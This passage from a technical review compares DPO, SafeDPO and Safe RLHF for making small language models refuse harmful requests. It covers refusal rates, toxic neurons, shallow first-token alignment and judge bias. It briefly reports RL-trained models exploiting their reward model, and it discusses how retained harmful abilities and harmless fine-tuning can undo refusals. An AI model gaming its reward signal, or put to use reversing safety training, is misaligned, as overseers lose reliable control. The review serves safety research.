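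Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on the held-out prompts. A pass over about 370 pairs at a batch size of 32 takes only 12 updates, so the refusal rates fell quickly. The team had chosen the largest learning rate at which the loss still fell, and a lower one might have reduced refusals less.

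DPO lowered refusal rates because the two answers in many training pairs were similar, like "No" and "Never". The models already refused most requests, so both answers were refusals in over 70% of the pairs. In one case, Gemma had written two refusals to a request about infiltrating a government agency, and after DPO it complied. Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of compliant answers, lowered refusal rates about as much as training on the full set.

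The proposed remedy is to train only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Without the adjustment, the score tends to be high whenever the rejected response is longer. The team compared filtering with two alternatives. One added an SFT term to the loss to reward the preferred response directly. The other replaced the data with human-labelled refusals and compliant answers from various models. The table shows the average change in the log-probability of the preferred responses.

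| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |

All three alternatives prevented the fall in refusals, and filtering raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did. The preferred responses still lost probability in the filtered runs, so this displacement alone does not show that a model has become less safe.

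Filtering discards most of the training data. Keeping 5% of the set leaves about 18 pairs, and refusal rates fell again when the team kept more than 15%. The lowest-scoring pairs mostly contained one refusal and one compliant answer, so a developer with safety labels could probably get much of the benefit by keeping only pairs of that kind. SafeDPO's rule is not strict enough to do this, because it drops pairs of two unsafe answers but keeps pairs of two safe ones.

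The evidence for the reversal comes from two models and one small set of prompts. The reversal seems less likely on data like BeaverTails, provided the pairs contrast safe answers with unsafe ones. The human-labelled pairs in the experiment were of this kind and caused neither displacement nor a fall in refusals, although the team trained on them at a fifth of the learning rate. Cherednichenko and Klypa found that preferred responses became much less likely when they trained Gemma-2 on PKU-SafeRLHF, but the model still became much safer. Displacement can therefore occur on this type of data without a loss of refusals.

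The risk is greatest for a developer who asks a cautious chat model to write both answers. Wang and colleagues got their lowest attack success rates from pairs the model wrote itself, but they used the best and worst answers from a pool, which should differ more than two random samples. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) also supports choosing distinct pairs. On Llama-3.1-8B, DPO worked better with 5,406 filtered contrasting pairs than with the larger set they came from.

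DPO can also reduce refusals because the labels favour compliance. Lu and colleagues trained their two OLMo copies on general human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on chatbot answers, and refusals of BeaverTails prompts fell by 7.7 and 10.2 percentage points. Users there mostly vote for helpful answers, so displacement isn't needed to explain the fall.

### Unequal learning from the two answers

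Zhao and colleagues look for a different imbalance, in how well the model "comprehends" each answer before training. Their measure for a prompt x and an answer y is

I(x, y) = H(y) − H(y | x)

H(y | x) is the model's average uncertainty about the next token when it can see the prompt, and H(y) is that uncertainty without the prompt. A large difference, H(y) − H(y | x), means that the prompt makes the model much more certain about what comes next. This difference has been called mutual information, although strictly, mutual information is an average over all prompts and answers and can't be negative, whereas the difference for a single pair can be.

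The measure was applied to 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, half with safe prompts and half with unsafe ones, using Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. The safe answer usually had the higher value on unsafe prompts, perhaps because cautious answers are predictable, while the rejected answer usually had the higher value on safe prompts.

To test whether the imbalance matters, the team split the pairs at the median gap and ran DPO on each half. Training on the unbalanced half produced wider reward margins but less safe models, which the team interpreted as overfitting. The difference in safety was small. For Mistral, the model trained on the balanced half did better by 1.28 percentage points (four answers) on StrongReject, a set of 313 harmful requests, and by 4 points (eight answers) on the 200 unsafe XSTest prompts. The two halves may also differ in other ways, such as the length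 or topic of the answers.

Balanced DPO multiplies the log-ratio of the preferred answer by one weight and that of the rejected answer by another:

weight on preferred = 2 · I(rejected)^α / (I(preferred)^α + I(rejected)^α)

weight on rejected = 2 · I(preferred)^α / (I(preferred)^α + I(rejected)^α)

At the chosen value of α = 1.5, a preferred answer with twice the mutual information of the rejected one gets a weight of 0.52, and the rejected answer gets 1.48. A further factor rescales the loss to keep each update's overall strength the same as in ordinary DPO. The table gives the percentage of safe answers on StrongReject.

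| Model | Before training | DPO | SafeDPO | Balanced DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 80.51 | 84.03 | 86.50 | 92.01 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 47.12 | 70.29 | 72.20 | 73.48 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 67.52 | 78.85 | 80.51 | 85.62 |

Balanced DPO was also the safest method on the unsafe XSTest prompts for all three models, and scores on mathematics and factual questions hardly changed. Estimating mutual information added 0.4 hours to a 1.5-hour run. On StrongReject, balanced DPO's gain over DPO was 25 answers for Qwen2 but only 10 for Mistral, and the Mistral gain could be chance. The team used only the unsafe half of XSTest, so the results do not show whether the models also refuse harmless requests more often.

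The test of the method's components on Qwen2 raises a further doubt. The weights alone raised the score from 84.03% to 85.30%, and the rescaling factor alone raised it to 86.58%. But if both weights are 1, the factor is also 1 and the loss is the same as DPO's. Either the factor-only run still used the weights to calculate the factor, or it was identical to DPO and the 2.55-point difference was due to chance. If it was chance, some of the method's other gains are no larger than the noise.

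The explanation is also hard to reconcile with likelihood displacement. On unsafe prompts, the weights usually weaken the upward push on the safe answer and strengthen the downward push on the harmful one, which should make the safe answer more likely to lose probability. The models nevertheless became safer, and tracking the log-probability of the safe answers would help explain why. The evidence comes from three 7-billion-parameter chat models and one dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, so the result at least applies directly to BeaverTails-type data.

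### Toxic neurons that stay in place

Other researchers have asked which parts of the network DPO changes. Each layer of a language model contains a block of neurons. A neuron has one vector, k, that determines when it activates and another, v, that it adds to the hidden vector x when it does:

neuron's contribution = f(k · x) · v

where f is a fixed function that is close to zero when k · x is negative. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied these neurons in GPT-2 medium, a base model with 355 million parameters. They trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's hidden vectors, then found the 128 neurons whose output vectors pointed most strongly in the toxic direction. Many of these vectors promoted swear words and insults. Subtracting a single one from the final hidden vector cut the model's toxicity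 score from 0.453 to 0.305, which is good evidence that such vectors help cause toxic text.

The team then ran DPO on pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences, one ordinary and one deliberately toxic. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, but the toxic output vectors hardly changed. Instead, small changes across the earlier layers shifted the hidden vector so that it activated the toxic neurons less. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypasses the model's ability to write toxic text without removing it. They support this by showing that they could return toxicity to its original level without retraining the model.

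*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej, Lee and colleagues, 2024) disputes how much of the improvement the toxic neurons explain. The team used DPO to train GPT-2 medium and three newer base models on the same kind of pairs. Then, in the pre-DPO version of each model, they set the activations of selected neurons to their average values after DPO. If those neurons accounted for the effect, toxicity should have fallen about as far as it did with DPO.

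| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons changed | Four groups of neurons changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The 256 most toxic neurons accounted for 24% of the toxicity reduction in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral and about 3% in the other two models. The rest came from small shifts in very many neurons. After DPO, slightly more than half of all neurons moved the hidden vector away from the toxic direction, and the others moved it towards that direction. The four groups in the table contain all the neurons that moved it away, sorted by whether their output vector is toxic and whether they were active before DPO. The team selected these neurons because they had shifted away from the toxic direction,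 so it's not surprising that changing them reduces toxicity.

A second test avoids this circularity by using no information from the DPO-trained model. The team changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, in whichever direction should reduce toxicity. This lowered toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models, but somewhat worsened a measure of text quality. The result shows that many tiny changes can produce an effect as large as DPO's, although it does not prove that DPO works the same way.

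Both teams conclude that the harmful ability remains after DPO training. They disagree less than they seem to about how DPO suppresses it, because reactivating a few toxic neurons may be enough to restore toxic text even if quieting those neurons was only a small part of what DPO did. The later paper explains the suppression better, since it covers four models and measures how much of the reduction in toxicity the toxic neurons explain.

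Both studies identify toxic neurons by how closely their output vectors match a single direction, which is a simplification. When Yang, Sondej and colleagues tried three directions on GPT-2, the same neuron could be toxic under one and anti-toxic under another. Both studies also trained models on synthetic toxic text and tested how base models continue provocative sentences. A model that gives burglary instructions in polite language may use quite different neurons, so the percentages should not be applied to models trained on BeaverTails.

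### The first few tokens of an answer

Safety training can also change a model's predictions unevenly within a single answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. They gave both versions of each model the same harmful answers to 330 requests and measured the KL divergence between the two versions' next-token predictions at each position. The divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer.

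Almost all of the chat models' refusals begin the same way. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its answers to the harmful requests. The base models have had no safety training, but starting their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. They had already learned in pre-training how a refusal continues, so safety training could succeed mainly by making the first words of a refusal more likely.

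The DPO loss depends only on the total log-probability of each answer, so a large enough fall in the probability of the first harmful token can make the loss small, even if every later token is as likely as before. The training data do little to discourage this, because few preference pairs contain an answer that begins harmfully and then corrects itself.

However, the chat models that Qi and colleagues studied had gone through their developers' full training, so the result does not isolate the effect of DPO. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) test DPO more directly in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*. They took versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B whose refusals had been removed and trained them on cleaned pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF. They then measured how much the training had lowered the probability of each token in 200 harmful answers.

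Ordinary DPO lowered the log-probability of tokens 20 to 100 in the harmful answers by an average of 3.3 each, which makes a token about 27 times less likely. After five passes over the data, its effect therefore extended beyond the opening words. Some of this drop may be general drift rather than targeted suppression, and measuring harmless answers in the same way would help separate the two. The harmful answers came from the same source as the training data, so other harmful texts may have lost less probability.

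The paper's method, Staged-Competence, raised the average to 9.0. It sorts the pairs from easy to hard, trains in three stages, and makes the current model the new reference at the start of each stage. This resets the log-ratios to zero, so the next pairs start with a gradient weight of 0.5 again. The deeper effect may therefore partly reflect a greater total distance from the original model. Across three sets of harmful requests, an average of 9.9% of answers were harmful, compared with 23.5% for DPO, and over-refusal on XSTest stayed near zero. Kumar and colleagues repeated the comparison on 45,175 pairs built from BeaverTails, and their method again gave fewer harmful answers than DPO. They measured only the final answers in that repeat, so the evidence for the token-by-token result still comes only from the PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF mixture.

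A model can also contain more information about harm than its answers reveal. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) interrupted harmful answers with the markers that normally open the assistant's turn and examined the hidden vectors at those markers. The further into the answer the markers were, the more easily a linear classifier could detect harmfulness from these vectors. The vectors for the answer's own tokens gave a much weaker signal. Safety training may therefore be shallow partly because the model fails to use information it already has.

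These results imply that a low attack success rate on plain requests is weak evidence of how a model behaves under other conditions. If harmful abilities remain and safety depends heavily on how an answer begins, a fairly small change to the model or its input can undo the training. Qi and colleagues made Llama-2-7B-Chat more robust by fine-tuning it on 256 examples in which the answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, mixed with ordinary requests. Success rates fell for all three kinds of attack they tested, in one case from 42–57% to below 5%. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

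Later fine-tuning for a harmless purpose is a more common threat to small open models, and it weakened Qwen-3's refusals. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. Penalising changes to the first five tokens of each answer kept the rate at 3.2% and left the quality of the summaries almost unchanged. Gemma's rate hardly rose even without the penalty. Because the danger varies between models, a developer should repeat the safety tests after every round of fine-tuning.

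## How DPO compares with reinforcement learning from human feedback

DPO learns from a fixed set of preference pairs, whereas in RLHF the model keeps writing new answers during training, so the reward model can score faults that appear in none of the pairs. RLHF also takes more memory, time and tuning. It is hard to tell from published comparisons whether RLHF makes a small model safer than DPO does, because most of them change the data, the labels or the amount of tuning along with the algorithm.

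### Safe RLHF step by step

The Peking University group that created BeaverTails also developed the best-known reinforcement learning method for this type of data. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single reward of ordinary RLHF with two scores and limits one of them.

1. Annotators give safety labels and two separate rankings, as for BeaverTails.
2. A reward model learns from the helpfulness ranking.
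3. A cost model learns from the harmlessness ranking and the safety labels. More harmful answers get higher costs.
4. The language model writes answers to a batch of prompts, both models score them, and PPO adjusts the language model towards high reward and low cost.
5. The software compares the average cost with the limit and changes the penalty on cost accordingly. Steps 4 and 5 then repeat.

The cost model needs both kinds of label. If C is the cost of an answer, and s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one, the loss for a pair is

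−log σ(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) − log σ(s · C(more harmful)) − log σ(s · C(less harmful))

where each s belongs to the answer beside it. The first term depends only on the difference between the costs, so it could not tell a pair of safe answers from a pair of unsafe ones. The other two terms push unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it, which gives the limit a meaning.

In effect, PPO then maximises

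(reward − λ · cost) / (1 + λ)

where λ is the penalty weight. Suppose that instructions for shoplifting have a reward of 2 and a cost of 3, while a refusal has a reward of −1 and a cost of −4. With λ = 0.2 the instructions score 1.17 and the refusal −0.17, so PPO favours the instructions. With λ = 1 they score −0.5 and 1.5, and PPO favours the refusal.

The update rule for λ is

log λ_new = log λ + α · λ · (average cost − limit)

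With λ = 1 and α = 0.04, one update raises λ by about 8% if the average cost is 2 points above the limit, and lowers it by the same amount if it is 2 points below. The penalty therefore shrinks once the model is safe enough, and training can focus on helpfulness. Two further terms, a KL penalty on each token and continued imitation of ordinary Alpaca answers, protect the model's existing abilities.

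Dai and colleagues compared this scheme with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights improved one quality but worsened the other, and even the best fixed weights gave smaller improvements than the adjustable one.

The researchers ran the procedure three times, starting from Alpaca-7B. In each round they collected new answers from the latest model and new human labels, and from the second round they added prompts that had drawn harmful answers from the previous model. Human annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. In human comparisons, the final model scored 238 Elo points above Alpaca-7B for harmlessness and 364 above it for helpfulness, which corresponds to winning about 80% and 89% of comparisons.

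PPO may not account for all of this result, because each round also added new data. In the first round, both answers were unsafe in 44% of pairs, and only 15% of pairs contrasted a safe answer with an unsafe one, far below the half expected if the two safety labels were unrelated. By the third round, both answers were unsafe in only 6% of pairs. A DPO run on the first-round data would not have included any of these later pairs.

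### The BeaverTails ablation

In the BeaverTails paper, Ji and colleagues tested which parts of Safe RLHF matter. They trained Alpaca-7B in five ways and used GPT-4 to compare each resulting model's answers with those of the original model.

| Training | Helpfulness wins | Harmlessness wins |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 85.57% | 82.57% |
| Safe RLHF, cost from the highest of 14 harm classifiers | 74.00% | 64.50% |
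| Safe RLHF, cost from the average of 14 harm classifiers | 69.43% | 59.07% |
| PPO on one merged ranking | 65.07% | 68.64% |
| PPO on HH-RLHF | 64.93% | 66.21% |

For the merged ranking, annotators weighed helpfulness and harmlessness together and gave a single order. Safe RLHF won 20.5 percentage points more often on helpfulness and 13.9 points more often on harmlessness. The merged ranking and HH-RLHF gave similar results, although their prompts and annotators were quite different. How the labels were organised and used seems to have mattered more here than their source dataset.

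All five methods in the table use PPO, so it is not evidence that reinforcement learning beats DPO. It does show how much two PPO runs can differ when only one has separate rankings for helpfulness and safety and a limit on cost. Separate rankings may also be easier to produce. Dai and colleagues found that annotators agreed on 69.00% of comparisons when judging helpfulness alone and 66.53% when judging safety alone, but on only 61.65% when giving a single overall preference.

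### DPO and PPO on the same safety data

Xu and colleagues compared the two algorithms on this type of data. They started from Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on Alpaca and used the 30,000-pair dataset released with Safe RLHF. They treated the more helpful answer as preferred when both were safe, and the less harmful one otherwise. They scored answers with the reward and cost models from the same release. The table gives helpfulness relative to Beaver, the released Safe RLHF model.

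| Training | Safety rate | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO from this model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further SFT on safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Repeated DPO, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Repeated DPO, round 2 | 99.7% | −3.27 |
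| Repeated DPO, round 4 | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO from the Alpaca model | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| PPO after further SFT on safe answers | 99.6% | +4.47 |

DPO's safety rate on the published pairs ranged from 55.4% to 95.8%, depending on the starting model and the filter. PPO reached 99.5% even from the weaker starting model. One plausible reason is that PPO trains on the model's current answers, so the dataset's answers don't need to resemble them.

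Xu and colleagues attribute the gain from further SFT to a better match between the model and the preference data. Part of the gain probably came from SFT itself making the model safer before DPO. Elsewhere, the paper gives a safety rate of 52.1% for an SFT model based on Llama 2. If that is the model after further SFT, its safety rate had already risen by 10.5 points before DPO, and the gain from DPO itself grew only from 13.8 to 19.7 points.

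The filters also explain why DPO scores so low on helpfulness in the paper's main comparison. The DPO model used there was trained without any pairs of two safe answers and had a helpfulness score of −2.86. Keeping those pairs gave a score of +2.46, higher than PPO's +1.69 in the main comparison, but a safety rate of only 80.8%. This more helpful run used the pairs that SafeDPO's rule would select.

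In each round of repeated DPO, the model wrote new answers, a learned reward model chose between them, and the model trained on those choices became the reference model for the next round. After two rounds, the model matched the PPO model on safety but was still much less helpful. The experiment did not measure over-refusal.

A second comparison used the HH-RLHF dataset. An independent reward model scored DPO at 0.611, repeated DPO at 0.678 and PPO at 0.718. GPT-4 rated PPO's answer above DPO's in 42% of comparisons and below it in 30%. Against repeated DPO, it rated PPO's answer higher in 36% and lower in 28%. PPO's leads are modest, and they are on general dialogue, in which safety is only one consideration.

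Xu and colleagues tuned PPO by rescaling the learning signal within each batch, using larger batches, and letting the reference model slowly follow the model in training. On HH-RLHF these changes raised the score only from 0.706 to 0.718, and PPO was ahead of DPO even without them. On introductory programming problems they raised a 34-billion-parameter model's success rate from 18.0% to 44.4%, compared with 38.6% for the SFT model. How much tuning PPO needs evidently depends on the task, and a poor result from an untuned run is weak evidence of what the algorithm can do.

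### SafeDPO and Safe RLHF in front of human judges

The comparison by Kim and colleagues is much more favourable to DPO-type training. They trained SafeDPO and Safe RLHF from the same SFT model, on the dataset that Xu and colleagues used. Five annotators then judged two answers from each model to 100 test questions. The automatic judges in the table scored answers to about 800 questions.

| Measure and judge | SFT | Safe RLHF | SafeDPO |
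|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, human annotators | 43.0% | 93.2% | 94.3% |
| Safe answers, cost model | 45.5% | 89.0% | 96.9% |
| Safe answers, GPT-4 | 53.0% | 96.6% | 100% |
| Helpful answers, human annotators | 86.8% | 49.7% | 49.9% |
| Helpfulness score, reward model | 0 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Helpfulness score, GPT-4 | 4.3 | 7.7 | 8.1 |

Human annotators rated the two methods practically equal, with a difference of about two answers in 200 on safety and even less on helpfulness. SafeDPO led by nearly 8 points when scored by the cost model. Dai and colleagues report that this cost model classifies about 86% of answers correctly, so errors that favour one model's style could account for much of that lead.

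SafeDPO differs from ordinary DPO in its swapped pairs and safety margin. Ordinary DPO trained on the harmlessness ranking came close to Safe RLHF on XSTest, but its harmless ratio on the dataset's own test prompts was 75.7%, compared with 89.0% for Safe RLHF. The choice of preference pairs therefore affects which algorithm appears to perform better.

The Safe RLHF baseline may also have been weaker than it could have been. Kim and colleagues cut its batch size to 8 because of memory limits, whereas Dai and colleagues used 16 per GPU in the original. If the 8 is also per GPU, Kim and colleagues' 16 GPUs would make up for the smaller batches, since Dai and colleagues had only 8 GPUs. Training on a fixed dataset was a bigger handicap, because each round of the original added new prompts and labels.

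Safe RLHF also varied more from run to run. Over three random seeds, its helpfulness score averaged 3.2 with a standard error of 0.5, while SafeDPO averaged 4.4 with a standard error of 0.1. The 4.2 reported for Safe RLHF in the main comparison came from a better run than average. Training a model only once is therefore riskier with PPO than with SafeDPO.

### Why helpfulness depends on the judge

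Human annotators found the SFT model the most helpful of the three, while both automatic judges found it the least helpful. The annotators' instructions explain much of this disagreement. For a test question about how to abuse a pet without anyone noticing, Kim and colleagues told the annotators to mark an answer with detailed methods as helpful but harmful, and an answer that suggested breathing exercises as harmless but unhelpful. They report that annotators of the original dataset often ranked the second type of answer as more helpful, so a reward model trained on these rankings learned to do the same.

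This can't be true of the whole dataset, because DPO on its helpfulness ranking made the model less safe. More likely, annotators inconsistently applied the rule to judge helpfulness without regard to law or morality, and the reward model learned a mixture of usefulness, tone and caution.

To remove some of this confusion, Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare helpfulness only where both answers were safe. It rated SafeDPO's answer more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 59.7% of these cases. This is a fairer test of the two methods than an overall score, but it doesn't measure how well the models answer ordinary requests, which matters more for everyday use than how helpfully they decline harmful ones.

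### Judging a model with its own teacher

A second problem arises when the judge resembles the model that supplied the training signal. Reinforcement learning can train a model to produce responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly, and a judge trained on the same data is likely to make the same errors.

Kim and colleagues showed this with two sets of judges. The first set had nearly the same training data, architecture and settings as the reward and cost models used to train their Safe RLHF model. The second set was trained on data from all three rounds of the original Safe RLHF project.

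| Training | Helpfulness, similar judge | Helpfulness, later judge | Harmless ratio, similar judge | Harmless ratio, later judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.2 | 0 | 45.3% | 45.5% |
| DPO on helpfulness | 4.9 | 10.0 | 36.0% | 37.6% |
| DPO on harmlessness | 0 | 0.5 | 73.0% | 75.7% |
| Safe RLHF | 10.0 | 4.2 | 91.3% | 89.0% |
| SafeDPO | 1.3 | 4.6 | 96.0% | 96.9% |

Both helpfulness scales run from 0 to 10, but they are anchored differently, so only the order within a column is meaningful. The similar judge rated Safe RLHF by far the most helpful model, while the later judge rated it below both SafeDPO and DPO. The harmless ratio hardly changed, perhaps because a yes-or-no verdict leaves less room for exaggeration than an open-ended score.

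This result casts doubt on part of Xu and colleagues' comparison. Their judges were not used in training, but they came from the Safe RLHF project and were trained on closely related data. The safety rates are probably sound, but PPO's large helpfulness advantage is less certain because a similar judge was most misleading on helpfulness. Circular judging is unlikely to explain the whole advantage, since repeated DPO was also trained using a reward model and still scored low.

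The later judges aren't fully independent either, because their training data include the first round of the same project and SafeDPO learned from related labels. The human comparison avoids this problem, so it is the best evidence on these two methods despite its size.

### Tests beyond the training data

The fairest comparison of ordinary DPO with PPO is in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, for which Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) trained LLaMA-7B with both algorithms, using the same SFT model and preference data. The data combined general instructions with about 10,800 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, each with one safe and one unsafe answer. The researchers also tested two relatives of DPO. KTO learns from separate good and bad answers instead of pairs, and ORPO adds a preference term to SFT and needs no reference model.

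The judge, Llama-3.1-70B, compared each answer with a reference answer that people had selected or checked. It agreed with human annotators on 98.4% of unsafe-answer judgements. The table gives attack success rates on the PKU-SafeRLHF test set and on two sets of prompts not used in training.

| Training | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
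| SFT, best of 16 answers | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |

Models trained with DPO were safer than those trained with PPO on the first two test sets and about as safe on the third. So with clean pairs of safe and unsafe responses, ordinary DPO matched reinforcement learning without fresh samples. Both methods also generalised to unfamiliar prompts far better than KTO and ORPO.

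In the best-of-16 row, PPO's reward model picks one of 16 answers from the SFT model, which gets no further training. This helped much less than PPO, which uses the same reward model to change what the language model writes. For many prompts, the SFT model may have produced no safe answer, or the reward model may have failed to pick a safe one.

The models rarely refused ordinary instructions, with rates of at most 2.2% for DPO and 5.2% for PPO. These instructions did not resemble harmful ones, so the rates can't be compared with those from XSTest. While tuning PPO, Janiak and colleagues found that false refusals rose steeply once the KL divergence passed about 6, so they set the KL penalty to keep it below that level. Over-refusal can therefore occur with PPO as well as DPO, and limiting drift matters for both.

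DPO's refusals offered alternatives or guidance more often than PPO's, but its answers to ordinary prompts were long-winded. The paper concludes that PPO best combines brevity with useful refusals, but its tables conflict on PPO's brevity. In one table, PPO's answers on the main instruction set were at least as concise as the reference 64% of the time. Another table implies 31%, so the claim about brevity needs checking.

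DPO's strong result also did not carry over to a second model, Qwen2. With DPO, Qwen2's attack success rate on BeaverTails was 42.4%, compared with 16.9% with KTO. These results deserve less weight because the researchers did not train Qwen2 with PPO, and the BeaverTails figure for the SFT version of Qwen2 conflicts with another table. They still suggest that the ranking of methods on LLaMA-7B may not hold for other models.

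### Toxicity, bias, truthfulness and privacy

Harmful requests are only one part of safety. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained Llama-7B and Pythia models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 100,000 HH-RLHF pairs. They first applied SFT to each model using the preferred answers, then trained it with PPO and DPO separately. They tested five qualities before and after SFT, and again after PPO or DPO.

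| Quality | Change by the end of training | Stage mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic continuations | No clear change | SFT slightly worse, then PPO or DPO slightly better |
| Agreement with stereotypes | From below 40% to above 80% | SFT |
| Failure to recognise immoral acts | From 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO | SFT, then PPO or DPO |
| Correct answers about common misconceptions | About 25% fewer | SFT |
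| Disclosure of private details | About 12% more | PPO or DPO |

PPO and DPO had similar effects on all five qualities. The data and the SFT stage explain more of the result than the choice of algorithm. In the training set, for example, 5.7% of preferred answers and 8.6% of rejected ones were highly toxic. SFT taught the models to imitate the preferred answers, including the toxic ones, and preference training then pushed the models away from the rejected answers.

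Two of the tests are sensitive to how readily a model says yes. In the stereotype test, the model was asked whether it agreed with a biased statement, so "yes" was the bad answer. In the morality test, it was asked whether an immoral act was against human morality, so "yes" was the right answer. A model that became more likely to say yes would therefore look both more biased and more ethical. Li and colleagues suggest this explanation for the stereotype result, since helpfulness data may teach a model to agree with users, but it could equally explain the apparent gain in ethics. Including moral acts in the morality test would have helped to distinguish better moral judgement from a greater tendency to say yes.

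In the privacy test, a user gave the model a personal detail, asked it to keep the detail secret and then asked for it. Preference training made the models more likely to reveal the detail. Neither algorithm can train a model to protect secrets when the preference pairs mostly reward doing what the user asks.

### What each method costs

DPO's clearest advantage is cost. Kim and colleagues measured training times for a 7-billion-parameter model on a machine with 16 GPUs.

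| | SafeDPO | Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Networks in memory | 2 | 6 |
| New answers during training | None | For every batch of prompts |
| Training the language model | 23 minutes | 9.2 hours |
| Training the reward and cost models | Not needed | 37 minutes |
| Human judgements needed | Helpfulness ranking, safety labels | Helpfulness ranking, harmlessness ranking, safety labels |

Safe RLHF took about 25 times as long in total. Most of the extra time went to the reinforcement learning stage, which must generate and score new answers before each update, and only about 6% went to training the reward and cost models. The ratio depends on the software and the method. MODPO's saving over RLHF, for example, was only about threefold.

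The six networks are the language model, the reference model, the reward and cost models, and two value models that predict future reward and cost. PPO trains the language model and the value models, and runs the other three without updating them. Full training with a standard optimiser takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per weight, while running a network without training it takes 2. At 7 billion parameters per network, Safe RLHF needs about 378 GB and DPO about 126 GB, not counting the memory for the text itself. LoRA greatly reduces both figures.

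Safe RLHF also needs more tuning than SafeDPO. SafeDPO has one more setting than DPO, its margin Δ. Safe RLHF adds learning rates for the reward, cost and value models, the strength of the imitation term, a limit on the size of each PPO update, and three settings for the penalty: the cost limit, the starting value of λ and how fast λ changes. Dai and colleagues also compared checkpoints within each run, using a small human evaluation and automatic scores, to find one from before the model began to exploit its reward model.

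Their three-round project cost about $70,000 for annotation and $120,000 for training equipment. Each round needed two weeks of annotation and one week of quality control, but only 10 to 20 hours of training on eight GPUs. Using the published labels avoids the annotation cost with either algorithm, but collecting new labels for a current model would be expensive for DPO too.

A developer could run SafeDPO about 25 times with the compute needed for one Safe RLHF run. That is enough to try several learning rates, filters and random seeds, each of which can change safety by more than the difference between well-run versions of the two methods. Comparisons that use one run per algorithm don't measure this advantage.

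### Which differences come from the algorithm

Fresh samples account for much of PPO's lead over DPO in the experiments by Xu and colleagues. Repeated DPO matched PPO's safety by training on new answers with the same DPO loss. It also replaced human labels with those of a reward model, reset the reference model each round and trained for longer, so fresh samples may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the result shows that the DPO loss itself does not prevent a model from becoming as safe as one trained with PPO.

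Cleaner data can close the gap between DPO and PPO without any fresh samples. Filtering raised DPO's safety rate by 24 points in those experiments, and Janiak and colleagues used only clean pairs to train a DPO model that was at least as safe as PPO on two of three test sets. PPO is less sensitive to unsuitable pairs and starting models, an advantage that matters most to developers who can't filter the data or run SFT on safe answers first.

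Tuning effort is harder to measure. Xu and colleagues studied what PPO needs to work well and reached a safety rate of 99.5% with it. Kim and colleagues used reinforcement learning as a baseline for their own method, and the baseline reached 89.0% on data from the same project. The two papers also used different starting models, judges and PPO variants, but in both, the method the researchers had worked on most came out ahead. Any comparison of this kind is likely to favour that method to some extent.

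The strongest remaining argument for PPO itself is that it makes models more helpful at a given level of safety. Xu and colleagues measured a large advantage, but they used a type of judge that can favour reinforcement learning. Human annotators found no such advantage over SafeDPO. A better test would start DPO and PPO from the same SFT model, give both the same fresh answers and labels, allow equal GPU time for tuning, and have people separately judge responses to harmful requests, harmless requests that look similar, and ordinary questions.

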